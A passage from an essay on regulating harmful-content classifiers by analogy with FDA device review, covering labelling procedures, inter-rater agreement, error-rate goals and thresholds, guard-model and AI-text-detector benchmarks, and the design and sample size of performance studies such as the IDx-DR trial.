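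| Not flagged (all truly negative) | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The classifier's measured sensitivity is 90 of 108, or 83%, and its measured specificity is 882 of 892, or 98.9%. It appears to miss one case in six, but the labellers made all the errors.

A perfect classifier's measured sensitivity equals the positive predictive value of the labels, so it falls when true positives are rare, just as the positive predictive value of a classifier's flags does. If the developer labelled 100,000 ordinary conversations, again with 100 true positives, labellers with the same error rates would correctly mark 90 as positive and wrongly mark 1,998. The perfect classifier's measured sensitivity would then be 90 of 2,088, or about 4%. A second, stricter reading of everything the labellers marked positive would remove most of this error.

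Wrong labels can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is. If a classifier learned from the same labellers and repeated their mistakes exactly, it would score 100% on both measures while missing a tenth of the people at risk.

The FDA advises against discrepant resolution, which here would mean sending only the disagreements between classifier and labels to an expert and then correcting the labels. Suppose a classifier misses 10 of 100 positives, and the labellers missed 8 of those 10 plus 2 others. Leaving false flags aside, the expert would see 4 disagreements, find 2 errors by the classifier and 2 by the labellers, and never see the 8 conversations that both had missed. The developer would count 92 positives, 90 of them caught, and report a sensitivity of 98% when the true figure is 90%. To avoid this, the expert must also review a random sample of the conversations on which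 the classifier and labellers agreed.

### A labelling procedure

The developer should first write down what counts as positive, with examples of borderline cases. For the suicide-risk classifier, these might include song lyrics, a short story the user is writing with the chatbot, a plan for next month, and a remark such as "I can't do this past tonight".

At least two qualified people should then label every conversation. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, the FDA recommends that labellers work without knowing each other's decisions. If they confer, a junior labeller may follow a senior one, and their agreement will be weak evidence that the label is correct. In the same draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to report the labellers' qualifications, the instructions they received, how much their labels varied and how the manufacturer settled disagreements.

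When labellers disagree, a more experienced person can adjudicate. A cheaper method is a majority vote, which *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) used to combine labels from a pool of 34 people who judged election-related posts. But an expert adjudicator can give reasons, which often expose a gap in the definition. If the developer then changes the definition, the labellers must recheck the earlier items. Some conversations will remain unclear, and dropping them would remove the hardest part of the test. The developer can instead calculate the results twice, counting the unclear conversations first as positive and then as negative.

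Neither the labellers nor the adjudicator should see the classifier's output. In *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices*, FDA statisticians Chen, Lu and Simonetti (2023) recommend masking in both directions and say the manufacturer should freeze the algorithm before anyone reveals the answers. The need for masking rules out a platform's old moderation records as a reference standard, even if there are millions of them, because moderators mostly saw items that software or users had already flagged and usually knew about the flag.

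Finally, the developer should report how often the labellers agreed before adjudication. The plain percentage can mislead when positives are rare. Suppose two people label 1,000 conversations, each marks 50 as positive, and only 15 of these are the same. They agree on 93% of the conversations, yet on most of the ones that matter they disagree. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for agreement by chance:

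kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each marked 5% at random would agree 90.5% of the time, so kappa here is (0.93 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or 0.26. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found this pattern in four real text datasets where fewer than 14% of labels were positive. Human coders agreed more than 85% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic that can handle more than two labellers, was below 0.45.

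*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) notes that kappa, by contrast, can be low or unstable when one label dominates, even if labellers usually agree, and therefore reports percentage agreement as well. A reviewer should ask for the full table of counts, which is enough to calculate both measures.

### How often people agree on safety labels

The largest recent figures come from *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), a study of safety systems for AI models that handle images as well as text. Two annotators decided for each of 27,819 items whether such a system should allow, warn, review or refuse. They chose the same action for 23,787 items (85.5%). Most of those matches (15,344) were items that both would allow, so the agreement rate mainly reflects harmless material.

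The researchers sent all 4,032 disagreements to adjudication, along with 932 items on which the two people agreed with each other but an independent AI model did not. This is a sensible way to catch human mistakes, but it would be a form of discrepant resolution if the model were the classifier under test.

*Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for 225 prompts that two or more people rated on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. The researchers then reduced these ratings to safe or harmful. They had picked borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier had misclassified, so ordinary prompts would probably produce more agreement. Even on these prompts, annotators who disagreed usually differed by only one step.

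Annotators can disagree even when they have relevant expertise. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) had two medically trained annotators score 88 chatbot conversations about cancer treatment on six aspects of safety. The annotators agreed on 56.8% to 88.6% of conversations, depending on the aspect.

These figures limit what a study can prove. A classifier that perfectly copied the first annotator in *Guarding with Judgment* would match the second only 85.5% of the time. One question in the FDA's draft is whether variation among clinicians is within commonly accepted limits for the task, but content moderation has no comparable limit. A regulator would have to set one for each category, or at least treat low agreement as a reason to demand a narrower definition.

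### AI models as labellers

Developers increasingly have a language model label the test items, which is far cheaper than paying people and spares human labelers from reading disturbing material. But *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of items from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The paper predicts that people would conflict more often but did not measure this.

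How well models match people varies with the subject. *IndicSafe* (2026), which tested safety in South Asian languages, compared GPT-4o with human annotators and found a kappa of 0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.66 for offensive or hateful speech and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. In the cancer study by Kouzy and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's overall safety rating matched the adjudicated rating in 72.7% of conversations, with kappas of 0.25 to 0.56 on the separate aspects. The model agreed with at least one annotator 86.2% of the time on average, but this measure is generous because the model had two chances to match whenever the two annotators disagreed.

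Detailed instructions help with labelling. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of automated judge with human labels on 236 chatbot responses. Specialised safety classifiers agreed with the human labels 69% to 87% of the time. Three general models with a generic safety prompt agreed 81% to 87% of the time, and giving them a written definition of the relevant category made almost no difference. Agreement rose to between 89% and 95% when the models instead received criteria written for the prompt the chatbot was answering. These criteria listed the harms to look for and the exemptions. The model that wrote them had the highest agreement. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a policy's general definitions are not enough for labelling hard cases, and human labellers may well need the same detail.

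Errors that the classifier shares with the reference labels are a greater danger than random labelling errors. Developers often train classifiers on examples that a language model wrote or labelled, as Anthropic did with its constitution. If the same model or a closely related one then labels the test set, the classifier can score very well by reproducing that model's errors. Submissions should never report agreement with such a model as sensitivity. The FDA's term, positive percent agreement, would be accurate.

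AI labels could still save much of the work. A model from a different developer could label every item, and human experts could then label all the items where it disagrees with the classifier, plus a random sample of those where the two agree. This is the FDA's design for a reference standard that is too expensive to use on every item. The random sample would need to be large because few of the items in it will be positives that both systems missed.

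### Whether harmful content has a correct answer

A critic could object that these procedures give false precision to matters of opinion, since most harmful content has no true label. Defenders of premarket review can reply that medical experts disagree too, and the FDA still clears tests that were evaluated against panels of experts. In its imaging guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they combine conflicting readings and, where appropriate, to account for the variation among those readings in their confidence intervals.

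The reply doesn't account for disagreements that further evidence can't settle. Two moderators may agree on every fact about a joke and still disagree about whether it is hateful. By contrast, radiologists who argue about a shadow on a scan disagree about a fact, and a biopsy or a year's wait may show who was right.

Lupus is a better comparison than cancer because its reference standard is a set of criteria that specialists agreed to use. A study built on such criteria can support the limited claim that the classifier applies a particular rulebook much as trained reviewers would, which is what a platform buying the classifier wants to know. It does not show that the rulebook is fair. High agreement also will not reveal a prejudice that all the labellers share, such as a tendency to read one group's dialect as aggressive, so the panel should include people who know the communities whose posts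 they are judging.

The objection is weak for the authorship of an essay, or for a plain statement that someone intends to die tonight. It is much stronger for categories on which trained reviewers often disagree even with detailed rules. For those categories, a regulator could let the developer report the classifier's agreement with a named panel but not advertise a sensitivity.

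## Setting the error rates a classifier must meet

A developer can measure how often its classifier is wrong on a labelled test set. A regulator then has to decide how many errors are too many. It can set a performance goal, which is a maximum error rate fixed before the study. The classifier must meet this goal even after allowing for statistical uncertainty in the result. A sensible goal depends mainly on how rare the harmful content is and how much harm each kind of error does.

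### How rarity determines the goal

At 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, only about 8% of the suicide-risk classifier's flags are correct, because 1 conversation in 1,000 is positive. With the same sensitivity but 99.9% specificity, false flags would fall from 9,990 a day to 999, and the share of flags that are correct (the positive predictive value) would rise to about 47%. The company would need about eight reviewers instead of 45.

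| | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity | Software that never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| True flags per day | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| False flags per day | 9,990 | 999 | 0 |
| Positive predictive value | 8% | 47% | None |
| Accuracy | 98.99% | 99.89% | 99.90% |

This improvement raises accuracy, the share of conversations a classifier sorts correctly, by less than one percentage point, because nearly all conversations are harmless and both classifiers leave nearly all of those unflagged. Software that never flagged anything would be more accurate than either classifier but would miss all 1,000 people at risk.

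A regulator can also work backwards from the positive predictive value it wants. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, does this for tools that predict which defendants will be arrested for a violent crime if a court releases them before trial. The calculation uses the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate:

sensitivity ÷ false positive rate ≥ (target value ÷ (1 − target value)) × ((1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence)

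For at least half the flags to be correct at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the classifier's sensitivity must be at least 999 times its false positive rate (a likelihood ratio of 999). At 90% sensitivity, the false positive rate can be no higher than 0.09%, the same demanding limit as in the earlier example of harmful posts. Pollanen estimates that the pretrial tools have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6, but they would need 32 for half their flags to be correct at a re-arrest rate of 3%.

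Half is an arbitrary target, though, and a service with trained reviewers can tolerate more wrong flags than a court can. A more practical target is the number of flags the staff can review. Ten reviewers who spend two minutes on each flag can read 2,400 flags in an eight-hour shift. If 900 of those are true, they can handle up to 1,500 false ones, so the false positive rate can be at most 0.15%.

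All these figures depend on an estimate of prevalence, which may be poor. If only 1 conversation in 10,000 were positive, only about 8% of flags would be correct even for the classifier with 99.9% specificity. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tested language models that check papers for fabricated references, lacked a reliable estimate of prevalence because published reports count affected papers, not affected references. If 2% of references were fabricated, only 4% of the flags from one model, GPT-5.1, would be correct. Prevalence did not change which tools were better, because sensitivity and the false positive rate do not depend on it. A regulator should therefore set the goal in terms of those two rates and publish the prevalence it assumed.

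### Weighing a miss against a false flag

Rarity alone can't show whether it is worth catching 50 more people at the price of 40,000 more false flags. For that, someone must say how bad each error is. The average cost of errors per conversation is then:

expected cost = (cost of a miss × prevalence × (1 − sensitivity)) + (cost of a false flag × (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

The best threshold has the lowest expected harm. Suppose the developer of the original suicide-risk classifier can choose among three thresholds. The table gives the total daily harm from errors, counting one false flag as one unit. When a flag only sends a conversation to a reviewer, a miss might be 500 times as bad as a false flag. When a flag sends the police, a false flag is much more harmful, so a miss might be only 20 times as bad. Both ratios are invented for illustration.

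| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Misses | False flags | Cost with reviewers | Cost with police |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% | 50 | 49,950 | 74,950 | 50,950 |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 100 | 9,990 | 59,990 | 11,990 |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 | 100,999 | 4,999 |
| No classifier | 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 500,000 | 20,000 |

The middle threshold is best for human review, and the high one is best for police visits. Using the low threshold for police visits would do more harm than having no classifier.

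Nobody can say exactly how many wasted reviews are as bad as one missed suicide risk, but a rough answer is often enough. In this example, the middle threshold is the best of the three for anyone who thinks a miss is between about 90 and 800 times as bad as a false flag, so people who disagree widely about the ratio could still agree on the threshold.

Some developers avoid the question by choosing the threshold that maximises sensitivity minus the false positive rate (Youden's J). This implicitly sets how much worse a miss is than a false flag, using the number of negative items for each positive one. For the suicide-risk classifier, a miss counts as 999 times as bad as a false flag. At a university where a fifth of essays are AI-written, a missed AI essay counts as four times as bad as a false accusation, which few universities would defend.

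### Capping false positives first

When a false flag amounts to a false accusation, people may find it easier to agree on the highest tolerable rate of false accusations than to decide how much harm each one does. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) calls this limit a policy cap. The institution chooses the cap, adjusts each detector's threshold until its false positive rate on human writing is no higher than the cap, and then compares how much AI writing the detectors miss.

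They tried this on three commercial detectors (Pangram, Originality.ai and GPTZero) and an older open-source one based on RoBERTa. The human writing was 1,992 pre-2020 passages from news, blogs, novels, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. Four language models each wrote a matching set of 1,992. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Detector | False positive rate at a cut-off of 0.5 | AI text missed at a cut-off of 0.5 | Missed under a 0.5% cap | Missed under a 1% cap |
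|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.35% | 0.05–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.25–2.9% | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Only Pangram met the 0.5% cap on false positives without detecting much less AI text. RoBERTa missed very little AI text at a cut-off of 0.5, but only because it flagged almost everything, including 95% of the human passages.

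GPTZero missed 100% of the AI text under a 0.5% cap on false positives, but less than 3% under a 1% cap. Its false positive rate was 0.71% at every cut-off tested from 0.1 to 0.9, apparently because it gave nearly every passage a score close to 0 or 1. No cut-off could lower the rate to 0.5% without also classifying all the AI text as human. A small change in a cap can therefore decide whether a useful product passes or fails, so a regulator should have a reason for the exact number.

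Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure errors, which tends to make every detector look more accurate than it is. For clearance, the developer should fix the threshold before testing on new material. A cap of 0.5% also allows only about ten errors in 1,992 passages, so chance could easily determine whether a detector passes.

Later tests mostly support the ranking, although none repeated the comparison under a fixed cap. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial products on 495 human passages written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. All three caught at least 99% of AI text written from a simple prompt but missed 10% to 18% of AI text that imitated a particular author's style. In a smaller check, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by Pangram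 or GPTZero on 200 human and 200 AI texts. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked Pangram first and GPTZero second among seven detectors, and found that Originality.ai caught more AI text but flagged more human text.

### What the cap must specify

A cap of "0.5% false positives" is incomplete until the regulator defines what counts as one item and as a flag. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero and Pangram on real applications to an American master's programme, for which each applicant had submitted about five essays. In the three admission cycles before ChatGPT could have been used much, any flag was almost certainly false.

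| Detector and verdicts counted as a flag | False positives per essay | Applicants with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed" with any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram, "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Under the strictest rule, GPTZero would meet a 0.5% cap per essay in all three years but exceed a 0.5% cap per applicant in at least two of them. If the university also counted "mixed" verdicts, Pangram would have wrongly flagged up to 12% of honest applicants. People suffer the consequences of an accusation, so the cap should apply to each person over a stated period, such as a degree course.

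Error rates also depend on passage length. On passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas measured false positive rates of up to 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, although they tested few such passages.

A cap also can't make up for an unclear definition of AI writing. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on the abstracts of published papers. Neither flagged any of the 306 originals from 2013 to 2015. After a language model polished the wording of those abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Whether these flags are errors depends on whether the institution allows such help. On newer abstracts, raising the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 only reduced the share of polished texts Pangram flagged from 85% to 80%. A university that permits AI editing therefore couldn't solve the problem by choosing a stricter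 cut-off.

### What guard models catch at a 1% false positive rate

The same method works for classifiers that screen chatbot conversations, often called guard models. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested several in *EXPGUARD* on requests about finance, medicine and law, where technical language can conceal harmful intent. One request was for ways to obscure high "haircuts", which in finance are reductions applied to an asset's value to allow for risk. The researchers measured how many harmful prompts each model caught with false positives held to 1% or 5%, and how it performed at its default setting.

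| Guard model | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% | Caught by default | False positives by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 86.2% | 91.3% | 89.5% | 2.4% |
| WildGuard | 67.0% | 78.2% | 75.3% | 3.2% |
| Llama Guard (first version) | 37.8% | 71.4% | 41.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 35.5% | 50.6% | 58.2% | 9.3% |
| ShieldGemma | 20.5% | 54.8% | 10.4% | 0.1% |

Llama Guard 3, which Meta released in 2024, caught only about 36% of harmful prompts at the 1% false positive limit. By default it catches more, but it wrongly flags 9.3% of harmless prompts. The usual summary score in this field, F1, combines sensitivity and positive predictive value at one threshold. Llama Guard 3 scores well above the first version on F1 (71.1 to 59.3), yet the first version caught more harmful prompts at both fixed false positive rates.

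Choi and colleagues, who built ExpGuard, trained it partly on prompts they had generated in the same way as the test prompts, which probably explains some of its lead. A language model wrote the specialist prompts, other models labelled them, and human experts checked only the finance labels. On existing public benchmarks, ExpGuard caught an average of 58% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 48% for Llama Guard 3 and 45% for WildGuard. WildGuard's results ranged from 91% on one benchmark to under 5% on another. A performance goal for guard models therefore means little unless it specifies the test material.

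Even a 1% false positive rate is a loose limit for rare harms. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, about 8% of the prompts flagged at that rate would be harmful for a model with ExpGuard's 86% sensitivity, and about 3% for a model with Llama Guard 3's 36% sensitivity. If each flag blocks an answer, the service would refuse about ten harmless requests of every thousand it received.

### Who should set the threshold?

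Many developers supply a score and let the deployer choose the cut-off. This is reasonable because the deployer knows how common the harmful content is on its service, how many reviewers it has, and what happens after a flag.

However, the deployer often doesn't know what a given cut-off will do. Jabarian and Imas note that commercial detectors do not disclose their thresholds in their customer interfaces, and that the same score means different things in different products. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models in Southeast Asian languages, found that the usual default cut-off of 0.5 was often a bad choice. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma had their highest F1 scores at around 0.1. On specialist prompts, ShieldGemma at its default caught only about a tenth of the harmful ones and made almost no false flags, which suggests the same problem.

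The deployer's interests can also differ from those of the people affected. A chatbot company short of reviewers could raise the threshold of its suicide-risk classifier to reduce false flags, but the classifier would then miss more people at risk, and nobody would notice. A university keen to deter cheating could lower the threshold of its essay detector, which would falsely flag more honest students and leave them to prove their innocence.

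The developer could reasonably be responsible for testing several thresholds, and the regulator for clearing those that meet the goal. The deployer could then choose any cleared threshold but would have to record its choice. Any other threshold would count as a new use, for which the deployer would have to provide its own evidence. If no threshold meets the goal, the developer needs a better classifier. Pollanen proves that rescaling the scores without changing their order cannot help, because the same combinations of sensitivity and false positive rate remain available.

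### One goal, several goals or a published curve

The simplest rule would hold every classifier to the same standard, such as at least 90% sensitivity and a false positive rate of at most 1%. Buyers could understand it easily, and developers would have little room to negotiate, but it would suit few products. The suicide-risk classifier would pass even though more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. The rule might also exclude a cheap filter for insults in a video game, where mistakes hardly matter.

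The rule would fail differently for essays. Suppose AI wrote 3,000 of the 10,000 essays at a university. A detector that just met the goal would flag 2,700 of those and 70 honest essays. About 97% of its flags would be correct, but 70 innocent students could face an accusation. An honest student's risk of a false flag stays at 1% even as the positive predictive value rises with the number of other students who cheat. The goal should therefore limit the false positive rate directly when flags lead to accusations, though the share of correct flags matters more for a review queue.

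Regulators can account for these differences by setting a goal for each use, as the FDA did with its 90% sensitivity requirement for skin-cancer software. But they must then make many contestable judgments about how bad each kind of error is, and developers will lobby over each one.

The regulator could instead require developers to publish the full ROC curve, which shows the trade-off between sensitivity and false positives. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) points out that finding the best threshold requires this curve. A deployer could then use it with its own prevalence and costs in the formula above. Developers should not be allowed to substitute the area under the curve, a summary in which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the study by Jabarian and Imas, GPTZero's area was at least 0.96 for every genre and model, yet it caught nothing under the 0.5% cap.

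Disclosure is inexpensive and does not require officials to judge costs, but it sets no minimum, and a school without a statistician may not know how to use it. The United Kingdom has declined to set a numerical error rate for the detection tools it accredits. For products in classes II and III, it would be better to set a goal for each use and also publish the curve. For class I products, publishing the curve could be enough. The goal for the suicide-risk classifier might be a sensitivity of at least 90% and a false positive rate of at most 0.15%, which ten reviewers could handle. The original version would fail because its false positive rate is 1%, and it would still fail at the high threshold because its sensitivity would fall to 80%.

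## Designing the performance study

Once a regulator has set error-rate goals, the developer must run a study that can show whether the classifier meets them. The trial of IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, is a good model. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI system the FDA authorized to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image.

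IDx tested its diagnostic software in two ways, and the developer of a classifier would need both. A small study checked whether the software gave the same answer when staff photographed the same person again, and a large one checked whether its answers were right for patients at ordinary clinics. These correspond to the analytical and clinical performance that European law requires.

### Analytical tests

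The small study involved 24 people, half of whom had the disease. Three operators with two cameras put each person through the whole procedure ten times. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a consultancy's copy of the FDA's decision summary, reports that 23 people always got the same result and one got a different result once. With so few people, the true share who would get inconsistent results could be as high as a fifth.

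As Chen and colleagues point out, such a study is cheap because nobody has to establish the correct answer. A developer can test a classifier in the same way, by changing something that should not affect the verdict and counting how often the verdict changes. For the suicide-risk classifier, the tests might be these:

| Property | What the developer does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Runs the same conversation ten times, on different servers | The verdict stays the same |
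| Length | Puts the same statement of intent at the start, middle or end of conversations of 200, 2,000 and 20,000 words | The classifier flags all of them |
| Format | Adds misspellings and emoji, or removes punctuation | The verdict stays the same |
| Language | Rewrites the user's messages as a second-language speaker might | The verdict stays the same |
| Unsupported language | Translates the conversation into Spanish | The classifier reports that it can't assess the conversation |

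The last test matters because the product's intended use covers only English. If the classifier left Spanish conversations unflagged, the company might assume they were safe.

Repeatability needs testing even in software, because a language model's scores can vary slightly with how a server groups its calculations. This variation changes the verdict only for conversations that score close to the threshold, so the sample should include plenty of those. The developer should also set an acceptable limit beforehand, such as a change of verdict in no more than 1% of repeats. All of these tests concern ordinary variation, so deliberate attempts to evade the classifier need separate tests.

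### What the IDx-DR trial did

A product can pass every analytical test and still give wrong results for real people. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes, none previously diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy, at 10 American primary care practices. The practices' own staff, who had never photographed eyes before, took the photographs after four hours of training.

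Expert photographers then took more detailed images with a different camera. Three readers at a specialist centre graded these images without seeing the software's output, and their majority grade was the reference standard.

The researchers could fully analyse the results of 819 people. Of the 198 with the disease, the software detected 173, a sensitivity of 87%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 90%.

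An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to a stricter reference standard, photographs taken by novices, and a less selective sample of patients. This is a strong reason to test classifiers on material from the setting where people will use them. For the suicide-risk classifier, that means conversations that fit its intended use, preferably from several services.

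The paper is less clear about its goals. Its abstract reports that sensitivity exceeded an endpoint of 85%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial did not show that the true figure was above 85%. The researchers formally tested the hypotheses that sensitivity was below 75% and specificity below 77.5%, and the results easily ruled out both. In a submission for a classifier, the regulator should require the whole confidence interval to be above the stated goal.

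Missing results can also distort estimates of accuracy. Of the 892 people who completed the trial's procedures, 40 had no usable grade from the reading centre and 33 had photographs that the software rejected. The researchers recalculated the results as if the software had been wrong about all 40 ungraded people, which lowered sensitivity to 80.7%. Chen and colleagues warn that a product can look more accurate by rejecting more difficult cases. A classifier likewise returns no result when a conversation is too long for it or the server times out. Since nobody would review such a conversation in practice, the study should count it as unflagged.

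Results can also change when users follow a different procedure. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the software on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. 63% received a result, compared with 96% in the American trial. The American staff could retake poor photographs and use eye drops to widen the pupils, but the German protocol allowed neither. The German trial also included patients already treated for the disease. A deployer could cause a similar gap by sending a classifier only the latest message when the developer had tested it on whole conversations.

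### Freezing the product and hiding the test data

The developer must fix the software version as well as the threshold before the study begins. IDx hired an outside firm to lock its software, hold the images and results, and carry out any maintenance, so that IDx had no access until the study ended. Nobody analysed the results midway.

A classifier that runs on the developer's servers needs similar protection, because the developer could change it without anyone noticing. An independent tester could keep and run a copy of the model, or at least record a digital fingerprint of the files and check it before every run.

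The developer must not have seen the test data either. Developers often divide one collection at random, train on most of it and test on the rest. Chen and colleagues call this a common pitfall because the two parts resemble each other too closely. If the data are conversations, one user's messages could end up in both parts. The test set should instead come from different users, a later period and, if possible, a different service.

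*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) retrained Meta's Llama Guard 3 on Taiwanese text. The new model's F1 score was 0.965 on held-out items from the same collection, but 0.645 on ToxicChat, a public set of real chatbot prompts labelled by another team. Differences in language and labelling rules probably explain part of the drop, but a buyer who saw only the first score would expect too much of the model.

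Developers may also train on public test sets, deliberately or not. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares guard models on published and newly written prompts and suggests that the gap in performance may reflect test data leaking into training. A regulator should therefore give little weight to scores on public benchmarks.

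Collecting new test data is expensive, so developers will want to reuse old data. For example, Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* describes how a later version of IDx-DR won clearance in 2022 using data from the original trial. The danger is that each new version will fit the old test data a little better without performing better on new patients.

The FDA's imaging guidance, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), discourages reusing test cases but sets conditions for it. The manufacturer should draw test cases at random from a larger collection that keeps growing, limit how often it uses each case, and log every access. Its engineers should see only summary results. The manufacturer should also report performance separately for old and new cases, because a much better score on the old ones would suggest that the software had adapted to them. All of these conditions would also work for test sets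 made up of conversations.

### How many conversations the study needs

Suppose the developer has improved the suicide-risk classifier so that its true sensitivity is 90% and its true false positive rate is 0.05%. Nobody knows these figures yet, so the study has to estimate them from a sample.

Such a classifier could not realistically pass a goal of 90% sensitivity. A product that exactly equals the goal has only about a 2.5% chance of passing, however large the study. Suppose, then, that the regulator sets the goals at 85% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate. The number of items the developer needs is roughly:

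n = (1.96 × √(g × (1 − g)) + 0.84 × √(t × (1 − t)))² ÷ (t − g)²

Here g is the goal and t is the true rate. The 1.96 limits a classifier no better than the goal to at most a 2.5% chance of passing. The 0.84 gives a classifier whose true rate is t an 80% chance of passing, which is the study's power.

For sensitivity, g is 0.85 and t is 0.90, so the developer needs 363 positive conversations. To pass, the classifier would have to catch about 322 of them, or 89%. For the false positive rate, g is 0.001 and t is 0.0005, so the developer needs about 26,000 negative conversations. The developer would expect about 13 false flags, and the classifier would pass with up to 16.

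By the same formula, the IDx-DR trial needed 149 people with the disease to have 85% power to show a sensitivity above 75%, if the true sensitivity was 85%.

A study needs more samples when the goal is closer to the classifier's true performance. A classifier with 95% sensitivity could pass a goal of 90% with 238 positives. Showing that a false positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,700 negatives, even if the classifier flags none of them. Epoch AI found no false flags by Pangram or GPTZero in 495 human passages, but the true rate for each could still have been as high as 0.7%.

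These numbers assume that the items are independent. If one user contributes 30 conversations in the same style, the classifier may get all 30 right or all 30 wrong, so they provide much less information than 30 conversations from separate users. The FDA's rules for devices like IDx-DR require manufacturers to justify any assumption that several samples from one patient are independent. The simplest solution for a classifier study is to use one conversation per user.

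Only 1 conversation in 1,000 is positive, so a random sample would need about 363,000 conversations to yield 363 positives. If two people each spent two minutes labelling every conversation, the work would take about 24,000 hours, or 12 years for one full-time employee.

### Enriched samples and their correction

To reduce this work, a study can use an enriched sample, which contains more positives than the real setting does. Partway through the IDx-DR trial, the researchers began seeking out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, who are more likely to have eye disease. Of the 319 people they recruited this way, 32% had the disease, compared with 19% of the other participants.

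A chatbot company could use a broad screen, such as a long list of keywords combined with another developer's model, to find conversations that might be positive. It must not use the classifier under test for this, because the sample would then contain mostly positives that the classifier can recognise, and the study would overstate its sensitivity.

The developer also has to label some conversations that the screen did not mark, because some positives will be among them. Suppose the screen marks 20,000 of a day's one million conversations, and the study goes as follows:

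| | Marked by the screen | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Conversations labelled | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Conversations that each labelled one represents | 2.5 | 49 |
| Positives found | 360 | 2 |
| Positives the classifier caught | 342 | 0 |
| Negatives found | 7,640 | 19,998 |
| False flags | 76 | 4 |

The developer labels 28,000 conversations instead of 363,000. Simply adding up the columns gives a sensitivity of 342 out of 362, or 94%. But each of the two missed conversations on the right represents 49 in the full day's traffic, while each one on the left represents 2.5. The corrected figure is:

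(342 × 2.5 + 0 × 49) ÷ (360 × 2.5 + 2 × 49) = 855 ÷ 998 = 86%

The same weighting lowers the false positive rate from 0.29% to 0.04%, because the screen selected harmless conversations that look alarming. With the correction, the classifier passes the false positive goal it would otherwise have failed, but it no longer passes the sensitivity goal, which it would have passed easily, because its sensitivity of 86% is too close to the 85% goal.

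The corrected sensitivity is also very uncertain, because it depends heavily on two conversations. The estimate would be 95% if the classifier had caught both, and 78% if the labellers had found four such conversations and the classifier had missed them all. So 363 positives are no longer enough when nearly all come from the screened group. The developer would need a better screen or a much larger sample of unmarked conversations. The false positive rate is less of a problem, because its upper confidence limit is still only about 0.07% even though four of the false flags each represent 49 conversations.

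The IDx-DR researchers made a milder correction, which raised specificity from 89.5% to 90.7%. They planned no correction for sensitivity, although enrichment was meant to bring in more severe cases and the software detected every patient above a certain level of severity. According to Innolitics, the trial of another retinal system kept 235 people the clinics enrolled in sequence separate from 420 in groups that allowed enrichment. This precaution lets a reviewer compare the two.

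Enrichment also inflates the positive predictive value. In the IDx-DR trial, 73% of positive results were correct, but that share would be lower in a clinic where the disease was rarer. The developer should therefore calculate the positive predictive value from the corrected error rates and a separate estimate of prevalence.

### Spectrum bias

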